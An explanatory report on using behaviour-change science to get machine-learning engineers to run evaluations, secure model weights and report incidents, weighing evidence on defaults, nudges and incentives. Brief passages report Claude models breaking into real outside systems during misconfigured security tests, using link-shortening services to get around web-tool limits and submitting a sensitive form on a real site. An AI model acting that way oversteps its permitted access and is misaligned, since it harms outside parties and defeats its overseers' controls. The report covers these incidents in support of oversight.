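# Getting machine-learning engineers to adopt safety practices: what behaviour-change science offers

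## The three practices and the science of changing behaviour

Behaviour-change science is the study of what makes people act differently and how large an effect each kind of intervention has. Much of it comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers have studied how to help smokers quit or get hospital staff to clean their hands. AI companies have a similar problem. They want their engineers to test models for dangerous behaviour, guard the models against theft and report what goes wrong, but engineers often don't do these things, even when they think them sensible.

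A machine-learning engineer builds and runs the software that trains AI models and puts them to use. Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Job Titles*, compared 36,081 early-career job advertisements, nearly all for internships, and found that technical occupations differ in how much of the advertised work is developing models, implementing AI systems, reporting on data or writing ordinary software. In one example, the applicant would improve data pipelines for models that predict trajectories. In a job like that, safety practices are usually extra steps in other work.

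European Union law now requires some of those steps. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties fall on the company, but it can meet them only if its engineers do the work.

### What the practices involve

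An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run to inform a safety decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (the company's staff use it) and external deployment. When a model is ready for the next stage, it waits while its engineer starts the tests, checks that they ran properly, records the scores and passes them to whoever decides. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May, staff compare a model's scores with levels fixed in advance before deploying it. They also weigh other evidence, such as expert attempts to make the model misbehave, because the scores are only indirect measures of danger.

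The practice includes writing new tests for failures that existing ones miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that was given to staff for limited use. They found failures that the existing evaluations had not detected. The company suspended access and built new evaluations based on those failures.

A careless set-up can also make the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three of these cases and a separate incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute.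 In it, the company blamed both a failure of operational security and faults in the models' conduct.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Engineers save weights during training, load them onto a machine to debug and move them between clusters. Handling them securely means keeping them in the approved store, loading them by the approved route and making no private copy, even when that route is slow. OpenAI lists controls including encryption, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs, and several of these slow engineers down a little. Companies can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the protection has to last until the company releases the model publicly or retires it.

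Reporting covers incidents, which caused harm or broke a safety rule, and near misses, which could have done so. Many look trivial at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The known cases did little damage, so an engineer who saw one in a log could easily dismiss it.

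Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour for review by safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership. Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and in 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally about a possible breach.

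Such reports are still useful alongside automated searches, which can miss incidents. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for its cybersecurity incidents, it overlooked another set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It discovered that set in August and found an incident from January in it.

### Why agreeing with a practice is not enough

Each practice immediately burdens the engineer with an hour of waiting, a form or an awkward conversation. The benefit is uncertain, comes later and goes mostly to other people. Suppose a check takes one hour, and once in a thousand times it prevents a failure that would do damage equivalent to 10,000 hours in total. On average the check saves ten hours, so it is well worth doing. But if the engineer would bear only one per cent of the damage, her share of that saving is six minutes. And when she skips the check, nothing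 goes wrong 999 times out of 1,000, so she is likely to learn to skip it.

Studies of practitioners are consistent with this. In industry, work on fairness, transparency, safety and related qualities of AI products is called responsible AI work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that awareness of such work has grown since 2019, but that people who recognise its value do not always prioritise it from day to day. In software security, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 practitioners for *DASP*. One, a senior engineer at a video-game company, said, "Making it work is more important in my organization than doing it securely." Interviews can establish that this conflict exists, but not how common it is.

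### COM-B and the Behaviour Change Wheel

People need more than a good reason to change their behaviour. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) presents the COM-B model, in which a behaviour (B) needs all three of capability, opportunity and motivation. Capability is the person's psychological and physical capacity for the behaviour, including knowledge and skill. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation covers all the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour, including habit and emotion as well as deliberate choice. The model draws partly on a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and partly on US criminal law, under which a prosecutor has to show means, opportunity and motive.

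Each component has two types. Capability is physical or psychological, opportunity is physical (time, tools, money) or social (what colleagues treat as normal), and motivation is reflective (plans and judgements) or automatic (impulses and feelings). Michie and colleagues hold that a behaviour needs all of these except reflective motivation. People often act without having formed a view, so a change to the tools can affect what engineers do even if they have no opinion about safety. Larios-Vargas and colleagues adapted the model to programmers by replacing physical capability with technical and non-technical skills.

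For the three practices, the components might look like this:

| | Running evaluations | Handling weights | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can tell a safe model from a broken test | Knows which stores are approved and how to load from them | Recognises a near miss in a log |
| Opportunity | Has computing time and a slot in the release schedule | Has an approved route that works with the debugging tools | Has a short form, and colleagues who use it |
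| Motivation | Expects somebody to act on the result | Believes that a stray copy could leak | Does not expect blame |

The components also affect one another. One engineer in the security interviews was annoyed at how slowly the legal and privacy departments reviewed his team's system. Such delays limit opportunity at first, and after some months they probably reduce motivation too.

Michie and colleagues work through a case that resembles the engineer's. Family doctors often fail to advise smokers to quit. An earlier study had found that one variable, worry about harming the relationship with the patient, was associated with how often doctors gave the advice. COM-B leads to a wider diagnosis. The doctors are able to give the advice and broadly in favour of it, but they are short of time, nothing reminds them, and they feel no reward for giving it or penalty for omitting it. Comparing doctors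 with one another would not reveal a factor that affects them all equally, however much it matters.

The Behaviour Change Wheel has COM-B at its hub, surrounded by nine functions that an intervention can have: education, persuasion, incentivisation, coercion, training, restriction, environmental restructuring (changing the physical or social setting), modelling (giving people an example to imitate) and enablement (removing barriers). An outer ring contains seven kinds of policy that support these functions, such as guidelines, regulation and service provision. Michie and colleagues drew both lists from 19 earlier frameworks, none of which covered every function and kind of policy.

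Two of the wheel's authors independently used it to classify the parts of an English tobacco strategy and agreed on 88% of the codings. For guidance on obesity, they agreed on 79%. This suggests that people can apply the categories fairly consistently, but the wheel's authors left open whether using them leads to better interventions. *Implementing strategies to prevent infections in acute-care settings* describes later uses of the wheel or COM-B in hand hygiene and antibiotic prescribing. *General practice chlamydia testing* cites a randomised trial in which an educational programme based on the wheel increased screening for alcohol problems. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial didn't test whether the programme worked better than one designed another way. It seems fair to treat the wheel as a good checklist for diagnosis and to look elsewhere for effect sizes.

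### Four levers

A lever, here, is a kind of intervention on engineers' practice. A company has four, and they act on different parts of COM-B.

Changes to tools and their defaults act on opportunity, through restructuring, enablement and sometimes restriction. Training acts mainly on capability, although explaining why a practice matters can also shift reflective motivation. Peer influence works through modelling and persuasion, and it also changes social opportunity because colleagues are part of the setting. One form of peer influence is the use of champions, respected colleagues who promote a practice within their own team. Another is audit and feedback, which means measuring a professional's practice and showing them how it compares with a standard or with their peers. Incentives and sanctions act on motivation alone. A bonus for secure handling doesn't help an engineer who has no workable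 approved route, and it may tempt her to pretend she complied.

People also mix up four ways of building a practice into the work. Take evaluations before release:

- A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding an option or changing its price much. A dashboard might show untested models in red.
- A default is what happens if the engineer does nothing, with another choice still available. The pipeline runs the tests after training unless she switches them off. If switching them off is easy, the default is also a nudge.
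- A gate is a point in the workflow that nobody can pass until they have done the required step or obtained a formal waiver. The release tool rejects a model that has no test results.
- A mandate is a rule that the step must happen, whether or not any tool enforces it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A policy that states this requirement is a mandate. It becomes a gate once the training system blocks runs from resuming without the document. Michie and colleagues were wary of relying on gentler methods, and criticised the British government of the time for following the popular book *Nudge* and neglecting other intervention functions, including coercion.

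### Reading the numbers

Studies of these levers mostly report effects either as a difference in percentage points (pp) or as a percentage of the starting figure. If engineers complete the evaluations for 40 of every 100 models before a change and 46 after it, the rise is 6 pp by the first measure and 15% by the second. The 15% sounds better, although both figures describe the same six extra models.

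An odds ratio is the odds of the behaviour with the intervention divided by the odds without it, and 1 means no effect. The odds here go from 40/60, or 0.67, to 46/54, or 0.85, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.28. The share of models that get their tests rises by 6 pp, not by 28%. A manager needs the starting rate to work out the gain from an odds ratio, because the same ratio would add only about 1.3 pp if the starting rate were 5% instead of 40%.

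The design of a study matters as much as the figure it reports. A randomised trial assigns people by lot to the intervention or the comparison, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in what they received. A cluster trial assigns whole teams instead, because engineers on a team share code and talk to each other. If half of them get a new tool, the other half will soon hear about it, which makes the groups harder to compare. Cluster trials need more people, because teammates resemble one another and ten of them provide less information than ten engineers from different teams.

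A before-and-after comparison measures the same people twice. It is inexpensive, but its results are easy to misread because companies tend to act after a bad spell, and the following months might well have gone better without any action. A survey records what people say they do or intend to do. It is useful for finding out what gets in their way, but it is poor evidence that their behaviour has changed.

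### Borrowed evidence

There are almost no trials on machine-learning engineers; only two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of tools that watch models in use, found considerably more evidence about technical performance than about effects on practitioners. So the evidence has to come from medicine, workplace safety and software security, where skilled people under time pressure also take precautions that mainly benefit others. In *Behavior Matters*, Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) applied COM-B and related theories to data scientists, but cautioned that researchers have rarely tested empirically whether such theories hold outside psychology and clinical research.

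Methods that work in hospitals might not work as well with engineers, who build their own tools. A doctor can seldom rewrite the hospital's ordering system, but an engineer who dislikes a default may be able to change it in a configuration file within a minute. A company can also use this flexibility to give every engineer a new default overnight. Many engineers can bypass a control altogether, or know how it works well enough to satisfy it without doing the work it is meant to ensure.

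Engineers also work to release deadlines. Larios-Vargas and colleagues describe developers who face pressure to deliver features quickly and leave security until the last stages. An evaluation before release falls due when that pressure is highest, so an average effect measured in a clinic with a steadier workload may overstate the effect in the week before a launch. Engineers also increasingly direct coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, so a reminder on the engineer's screen may appear after the agent has done the copying.

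## Finding what blocks a practice and choosing a lever

Before choosing an intervention, a company has to describe the behaviour it wants, measure how often engineers do it now and find out what stops them. It can then pick an intervention that addresses the obstacle and predict its effect. Training courses and reminders are easy to arrange, but they won't help much if engineers skip evaluations because they can't get computing time.

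### Describing the behaviour

A usable description of a safety practice states who does what, to which object, when and where. For example, before asking for approval to deploy a model to staff, the engineer responsible for it runs the full current test suite on the version she wants to deploy, in the company's evaluation pipeline, and attaches the results to her request. "Take evaluations seriously" describes an attitude instead. Two managers could watch the same engineer and disagree about whether she does it, and she couldn't tell from the phrase what to do differently.

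Each detail has a purpose. Unless one engineer is responsible, everyone on the team can assume somebody else ran the tests. Without "the version she wants to deploy", she could test a copy saved earlier in training, which may behave differently. Specifying the time rules out tests that finish after the decision, and specifying the place ensures a system keeps a record.

The other two practices need the same treatment:

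| Slogan | Checkable act | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Take evaluations seriously | The engineer responsible for a model runs the full test suite on the version to be deployed before she asks for approval | Release requests, matched to test results for the same version |
| Handle weights securely | An engineer who needs weights for debugging loads them with the approved tool and makes no copy outside the approved store | Access logs, and scans of other storage |
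| Report incidents | An engineer who sees a model get round a restriction files the short form on the same working day | The time of the event in the transcript and the time of the report |

It helps to describe one behaviour at a time. An engineer may always start a test but hardly ever investigate a strange score. The causes probably differ too, since starting the test may need only computing time, while investigating the score needs skill and a manager who will accept a delay.

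The act should also be worth doing for its own sake. Deng and colleagues found many practitioners who feared that responsible AI work in their companies was becoming a box-ticking exercise, and several of the studies they reviewed describe documentation that had become merely a compliance task. A target such as "the engineer completes the evaluation form" can be checked, but she can meet it without learning anything about the model.

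### Taking a baseline from logs

The baseline is the share of occasions on which engineers currently do the act. For evaluations, the occasions are all release requests, including those with no test results. If a company had 100 release requests in the past six months and 40 came with complete results for the right version, its baseline is 40%.

Asking engineers would be quicker but would probably produce a higher figure. An engineer who ran every test before her last big launch may sincerely believe that she always does, and she knows which answer the company would like. Research on responsible AI work also relies heavily on what people report. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

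Logs have faults too. They show that a test ran, but not that anybody looked at the scores. A coding agent may have started the run under the engineer's account, which matters if the company wants her to check the set-up herself, but not if it only wants models to be tested. Incident reports are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Ten reports a month could be half of the total or a twentieth. To estimate the share of incidents that get reported, a company can have someone count the incidents in a random sample of transcripts and check how many of them an engineer had already reported.

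### What stops engineers

Once the company has a baseline, it can ask why the practice wasn't followed in some cases, using COM-B to group the reasons. There is a worked example from software security. Larios-Vargas and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies, for about an hour each. They identified 33 drivers, meaning things that need to happen or change before developers adopt security practices, and sorted them into seven groups. The groups cover the organisation's culture, developers' attitudes and guidelines, their understanding of risks and benefits, the kind of application they build, the justification for restrictions, support while they write code, and their security skills.

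Of the 28 interviewees, 27 mentioned whether the organisation promotes or requires security, and 27 mentioned the effort of learning or applying it. Only nine talked about learning from actual incidents. These counts are weak evidence of which driver matters most, because the researchers recruited the engineers from their own industry contacts and based their questions on COM-B and theories about confidence, which made those subjects likely to come up. The drivers are more useful as prompts for a company's own interviews.

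The company's choice of interviewees also matters. Six of the 19 engineers mentioned the usability and accuracy of security tools, but none of the nine specialists did. Six of the specialists mentioned building the tools into the development workflow, compared with five of the engineers. The samples are small enough that chance could explain these differences. Still, a company that asks only its safety team why engineers skip evaluations could fail to learn that the tests keep raising false alarms.

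Some of the drivers may work against each other. Eighteen interviewees mentioned the value of a dedicated security role, but Larios-Vargas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers became more relaxed about security when experts were there to back them up. If an AI company sets up a central evaluation team, its other engineers might test less.

Engineers sometimes skip a practice because they think it doesn't apply to them. One interviewee worked on a private telecommunications network and thought some of the security rules were unnecessary there. Another wrote code for embedded systems and expected security to come from a higher level. An engineer with a small research model could make a similar argument about evaluations designed for the company's largest models. If she is right, the company should narrow the rule instead of trying to change her behaviour.

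For AI work itself, the most common barriers are missing expertise and low priority. Among 161 studies, Deng and colleagues counted more than 120 in which even practitioners responsible for such work lacked sufficient knowledge or training, and more than 120 in which companies gave it less priority than other AI development. At least 80 studies must have reported both barriers. In more than 100, the available guidance was too abstract for practitioners to apply to the systems they were building.

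The missing expertise is often specific. In one of the studies, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. In another, participants tried to make a model fair to both sexes by deleting the column that recorded sex. This fails because other columns often contain much the same information. Similarly, an inexperienced engineer running a safety evaluation may conclude that a model is safe when it refused every question because of a formatting error.

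Safety practices that have low priority get too little time and too few people. Practitioners said they had to fit their checks into schedules set by model developers or product teams, which left time for only a superficial evaluation. The problem was worse in start-ups. Most of this research concerns older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues single out the leading AI laboratories as a gap for future work. The laboratories have more money and safety staff than the average company but also very tight release schedules, so it is hard to guess whether their barriers are larger or smaller.

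A company can learn how much each barrier matters by sorting its own missing cases by cause. In the example, 60 of 100 release requests lacked complete results. Suppose the logs and some short conversations show that in 30 cases the engineer couldn't get computing time before the deadline, in 18 the tests crashed and nobody reran them, and in 12 the engineer had the time and a working test suite but never started. A reminder could directly help only with those 12, so even if it worked every time, the completion rate would rise only from 40% to 52%. Reserving computing time for evaluations could raise it to 70% at most. The actual gains may be smaller, since an engineer who gets computing time may still run into a crash, but these upper limits are often enough to rule out a lever before the company spends anything on it.

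### The objection that this blames engineers

Critics argue that behaviour-change methods treat a failure of the organisation as a failure of its staff. Recent interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations support part of this criticism. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers' organisations rewarded speed over rigour, and raising a concern could harm them professionally. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concluded that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference."

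Her conclusion is compatible with the 120 studies that found missing expertise, because an engineer can know that a model might treat people unfairly without knowing which test would detect it. Training could teach engineers which test to use, but it couldn't give them the authority to delay a launch. The Manchester findings rest on engineers' own accounts, and people tend to blame their circumstances for what they fail to do. The researchers plan a larger survey, but it would also collect self-reports.

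Defenders of COM-B can reply that the model already includes the organisation, under opportunity. If an engineer has no computing time and a manager who resents delays, someone using COM-B would attribute both problems to the organisation rather than the engineer.

This answers the objection to the model, but not the objection to how companies are likely to use it. The manager who commissions the diagnosis usually also chooses the remedy. Training is easy for her to arrange and doesn't affect the release schedule, whereas reserving computing time means taking it from another team. One safeguard is to apply the same method to managers, with a target behaviour such as "The release manager reads the results before she approves deployment, and records a reason if she goes ahead despite a failed test." This can be checked as easily as anything expected of the engineer. If the logs show that managers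 approve untested models every week, the company should start by changing the managers' behaviour.

If engineers lose promotions for raising concerns and senior managers want it that way, a better reporting form won't help. Behaviour-change science can help a company get its staff to do what it wants, but diagnosing what blocks a practice may show that the company doesn't want the practice enough to accept the trade-offs.

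### A ranking of what interventions achieve

If the diagnosis leaves several possible levers, a company can compare their likely effects using a broad review by Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*. They gathered meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, on behaviours from recycling to condom use. They grouped the interventions by what each was meant to change and averaged the effects as odds ratios. They call an average negligible below 1.44, small from 1.44, medium from 2.48 and large from 4.27.

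The last column of this table applies each average to the company that tests 40% of its models.

| What the intervention is meant to change | Average odds ratio | Size | 40% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: resources that make the act easier | 4.89 | Large | 77% |
| Habits | 2.65 | Medium | 64% |
| Social support: help from other people | 2.53 | Medium | 63% |
| Material incentives | 2.47 | Small | 62% |
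| Descriptive norms: what others do | 2.20 | Small | 59% |
| Behavioural attitudes: views of the act itself | 2.09 | Small | 58% |
| Behavioural skills: practice in the act itself | 1.99 | Small | 57% |
| Monitors and reminders | 1.90 | Small | 56% |
| Emotions | 1.60 | Small | 52% |
| Injunctive norms: what others approve of | 1.53 | Small | 50% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | Negligible | 49% |
| General attitudes | 1.35 | Negligible | 47% |
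| Trustworthiness of institutions | 1.27 | Negligible | 46% |
| General skills, such as self-control | 1.23 | Negligible | 45% |
| Knowledge | 1.11 | Negligible | 43% |
| Legal and administrative sanctions | 0.80 | Negligible | 35% |

Each of the four levers appears in several rows of the table. A change to tools and defaults mostly improves access. A lecture on AI risk adds knowledge, while having engineers practise on a faulty evaluation builds behavioural skills. Peer influence, including audit and feedback, covers norms and social support. Incentives and sanctions are far apart in the table, but an average of 0.80 for sanctions doesn't mean that they always backfire. Albarracín and colleagues note that COVID-19 vaccination mandates succeeded in many places.

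How much a given odds ratio raises a completion rate depends on the starting rate. A medium effect is an odds ratio of 2.48. At a starting rate of 40%, the odds are 40/60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 2.48 gives odds of 1.65, and 1.65 divided by 2.65 is a completion rate of about 62%, a gain of 22 percentage points. At a starting rate of 90%, the same effect raises the odds from 9 to 22.3 and the completion rate to about 96%, a gain of only 6 percentage points.

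The second company may still value its gain highly, because its untested models fall from ten in every hundred to about four. That eliminates more than half of its misses, compared with a little over a third at the first company. For a common and important practice, it makes sense to track misses as well as the completion rate.

Albarracín and colleagues write that an odds ratio of 2 makes a behaviour twice as likely, though they add that its practical meaning depends on the baseline. An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles the likelihood only when the behaviour is rare. If 40% of people already do something, it raises the share to 57%, not 80%.

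### Why correlations mislead

A factor that correlates with behaviour in a survey may be a poor lever for changing that behaviour. In the same review, Albarracín and colleagues compared such correlations with the results of interventions aimed at the same factors, and the correlations were usually much stronger. General attitudes had a medium correlation with behaviour, but attempts to change them had a negligible effect on what people did. So if a company's survey shows that engineers with a positive attitude to safety run more evaluations, that doesn't show that improving everyone's attitude would lead to more evaluations.

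One likely explanation is that behaviour also shapes attitudes. An engineer who has to run evaluations may come to think of herself as someone who cares about them. In one meta-analysis, financial knowledge correlated at 0.29 with good financial behaviour overall, but at only 0.09 when researchers measured the behaviour after the knowledge. Students who believe they can improve their abilities do better at school, yet teaching students this belief had almost no effect on their results, even in the experiments that succeeded in changing the belief.

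Comparing engineers who comply with those who don't is still useful for generating ideas. The company then needs to change the suspected cause for some teams and see whether their behaviour changes.

### How far to trust the averages

The ranking looks more precise than it is. Thinking About Behavior's *Determinants of behavior and their efficacy as targets of behavioral change interventions*, a blog post about the review, argues that the review's averages mix unlike behaviours, populations and settings, that published meta-analyses favour positive results, and that the thresholds are arbitrary. The table supports the last objection, since it classes material incentives as small at 2.47 and social support as medium at 2.53. From a baseline of 40%, the two differ by less than 1 percentage point. Albarracín and colleagues excluded meta-analyses with extreme publication bias, which partly addresses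 the second objection but leaves milder bias in place.

Studies within one row can differ widely, as they do for access. In experiments, small business loans to women had practically no effect on their control over household spending. Making organ donation the default on a form had a medium effect, and taxing alcohol had a large effect on drinking. Reserving computing time for evaluations differs from all of these, so a company that does it can't count on an odds ratio of 4.89.

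Averaging can produce a wrong answer from sound studies. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) examined a meta-analysis that reported almost no average effect from attempts to correct scientific misinformation. Some of its figures measured how far people corrected a false belief, and others measured how much of the belief remained. Both were substantial, which means the corrections had partly worked, but one counted as positive and the other as negative, so they nearly cancelled out in the average.

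The rows of the ranking also come from separate experiments. Hardly anyone has tested reminders against incentives on the same people doing the same task, and Albarracín and colleagues call for more trials that do so. Until then, a difference between two rows could be due to the populations or behaviours studied. The broad pattern is more believable than the exact order. Interventions that only give people information are near the bottom, and those that make the act easier or provide help are near the top. COM-B would also predict this pattern for engineers who already know about the risks.

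### Nudges outside the journals

Published studies tend to exaggerate effects, and this exaggeration has been measured best for nudges. Two large "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services, gave researchers the results of all their trials in the United States. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, compared 126 of these randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 percentage points in the nudge-unit trials.

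The working paper, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), reports that the government nudges were mostly letters and emails that simplified a message, reminded people of something or told them what others do. One postcard encouraged residents to repair their homes to meet the local code. The median group that received a nudge contained 10,006 people in the government trials and 484 in the journal studies.

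That difference in size matters because researchers and journals select which results to publish. In a small trial, chance can easily push the measured effect a few points up or down, so only a big difference counts as statistically significant. If researchers write up only the trials with significant results, the published record will mostly contain trials where the effect was big or chance inflated it. The working paper estimated that a trial without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of publication. After correcting for this, it put the average journal effect at 3.2 pp.

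In the 2022 version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. The academic studies used more face-to-face contact, for instance, while the government units relied on mail and email.

Some of the journal figures were wrong. The bloggers at Data Colada, which covers research methods, read the original papers behind the largest effects. The top three came from a Swedish supermarket, where a researcher dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. The study compared these shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales rather than with those of a randomly chosen group. A 27 pp increase attributed to another nudge came from schools that had also brought in a professional chef, and most of that difference had existed before the experiment. After DellaVigna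 and Linos dropped the faulty studies, the journal average fell from 8.7 to 6.4 pp, still more than four times the government figure.

The government figure may be too low for defaults, because the units could rarely change them and the comparison left out the one trial that did. It may also be too low for prompts inside a tool that an engineer uses every day, which are unlike letters to strangers, although engineers already see many prompts. For an email or a dashboard message, 1.4 pp is a more sensible starting point than 8.7 pp.

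### Whether nudges work at all

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of nudges that had reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary between people). When they corrected statistically for missing studies, the average fell to 0.04.

The result differed by type of nudge. For nudges that provide information, and for those that remind people or help them stick to a plan, the evidence favoured an average effect of about zero. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the corrected average was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, they found weak evidence for a positive effect of nudges overall. They also found large differences between studies,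 and so accept that some nudges may work. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate-related behaviour after correcting for publication bias. Bartoš worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

The correction assumes that true effects are spread evenly on both sides of their average. With an average near zero, there should be about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. But as Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out, 91% of the effects in the data are positive, and the model treats the shortage of harmful nudges as a sign that researchers didn't publish them. It's also possible that few nudges do harm, most do almost nothing and a small number work well, which would produce much the same published results.

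Replication Index also calculated the average effect of only the nudges that truly help according to the corrected model, and got 0.26. A company can't count on this figure, because it doesn't know in advance whether its nudge will be one of them. Either way, a nudge that a company picks without a specific reason has a good chance of doing very little. This applies most to reminders and information, which are also the cheapest to try.

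### Making a prediction

These findings give very different forecasts for a reminder at the company that tests 40% of its models. The average effect of reminders in the ranking would take it to 56%. In the journal trials, nudges raised a baseline of 26% by 8.7 percentage points, an odds ratio of about 1.5, which would take the company to 50%. In the government trials, they raised a baseline of 17.2% by 1.4 percentage points, an odds ratio of about 1.1, which would take it to 42%. The best guess for a plain message is 42%, because it comes from the only one of these sources that includes the failed trials as well as the successful ones.

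The diagnosis supports the same conclusion. For only 12 of the 60 missing evaluations, the engineer could have run the tests but didn't start. To raise the share of models tested to 56%, a reminder alone would have to get all 12 of these evaluations run, plus several that it couldn't affect directly. An intervention on computing time could affect 30 of the missing evaluations. If it got half to two-thirds of those run, the company would test between 55% and 60% of its models.

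It helps to write the forecast down before the change, with the date when someone will check it. In the government comparison, people who were asked to guess the average effect of the nudge units' trials gave a median of 4 pp, nearly three times the true figure. Nudge practitioners came much closer, with a median of 1.95 pp. An engineering manager who has never run such a trial will probably be too optimistic as well. If she writes "computing slots: 40% to at least 55% within the next 100 release requests" and the rate reaches only 44%, she has reason to return to the 60 cases and look for what she missed.

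## Changing tools and defaults

Reserving computing time for evaluations changes an engineer's surroundings without trying to change her opinions. A company can also change the software she works in, by starting tests automatically, showing her a result while she is still working on the model, or replacing a risky function with one that makes the mistake impossible. Much of the evidence on such changes comes from software security.

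### Why people keep a default

People keep defaults partly to save the effort of finding the right setting. They also take a default as advice. A new engineer who finds 12 of 40 tests switched on will probably assume that someone who understood the tests chose those 12. Finally, people postpone decisions and treat what they already have as normal, so giving it up feels like a loss.

In a randomised study from 2020, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues measured the effect in two Californian emergency departments. Every four weeks, they changed the number of opioid tablets that the prescribing software filled in by default, which prescribers could overwrite. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default raised the prescribed quantity by 0.19 tablets on average, so cutting the default from 15 tablets to 5 would remove about two tablets from the average prescription. Prescribers still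 used their own judgement, but the change took very little work and nobody had to attend a course.

Defaults are harder to apply to evaluations than to prescriptions. A prescriber has to enter some number anyway, so accepting the default saves her time, but an engineer who accepts a default evaluation may have to wait two hours each time it runs. If she can switch the tests off with one line in a configuration file, opting out soon becomes the easy choice, and she only has to do it once. A company that relies on a default should therefore make the tests fast or run them while the engineer is doing something else.

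Defaults can also do harm, for the same reasons they can help. PyCrypto, a popular Python library for encryption, used a method called ECB unless the programmer chose another. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible, and programmers who trusted the default got weak encryption. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues point out in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018) that the library's documentation didn't warn against ECB.

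### A safe option that nobody picks

Providing a safe tool is different from making it the default. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier experiments in which 40 computer science students built the registration page for a university social network. Half used Spring, a programming framework with a ready-made component for secure password storage, which means keeping only a scrambled form of each password, from which a thief can't easily recover the original. The other half used plain Java and had to build secure storage themselves.

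The researchers asked only half of the students to store the passwords securely. Of the 20 they didn't ask, none did so, although some had Spring's component available. Two tried and gave up. Of the 20 they asked, 12 achieved some level of security. Among those 12, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7 for quality, while the scores in plain Java ranged from 2 to 6.

The request got students to attempt secure storage, and the settings built into Spring's component then got the details right. Like that component, an evaluation library that engineers must remember to use helps only those who already set out to do the task. A project template that already calls the library would both start the evaluation and handle its details.

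Of the 28 students with insecure solutions, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina and colleagues checked this by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers for much the same task. As with the students, asking for security had a statistically significant effect. Offering €200 instead of €100 had no detectable effect, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. The freelancers' work was similar in quality to the students'.

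Some of the freelancers said they would always store passwords securely, but their first submissions were insecure. Others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. According to Sophos News (2019), only 15 of the 43 used salting, which adds random data to each password before scrambling it to make the result harder to crack.

*The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* (Rauf, Petre and colleagues, 2022) relates such results to psychological research on why people fail to reach their own goals. Security is a secondary task for most programmers, and it takes mental effort that their main task already uses. The paper cites an experiment in which 53% of participants failed to connect their knowledge of a vulnerability with the code in front of them. A tool that alerted those programmers at the right point could have helped, whereas more knowledge might not have.

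### Removing the hazard

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls, such as a guard over a blade. Administrative controls, such as rules, training and warning signs, rank below these. Protective equipment, such as gloves, comes last.

The table applies this ranking to a hazard from Anthropic's security tests, in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

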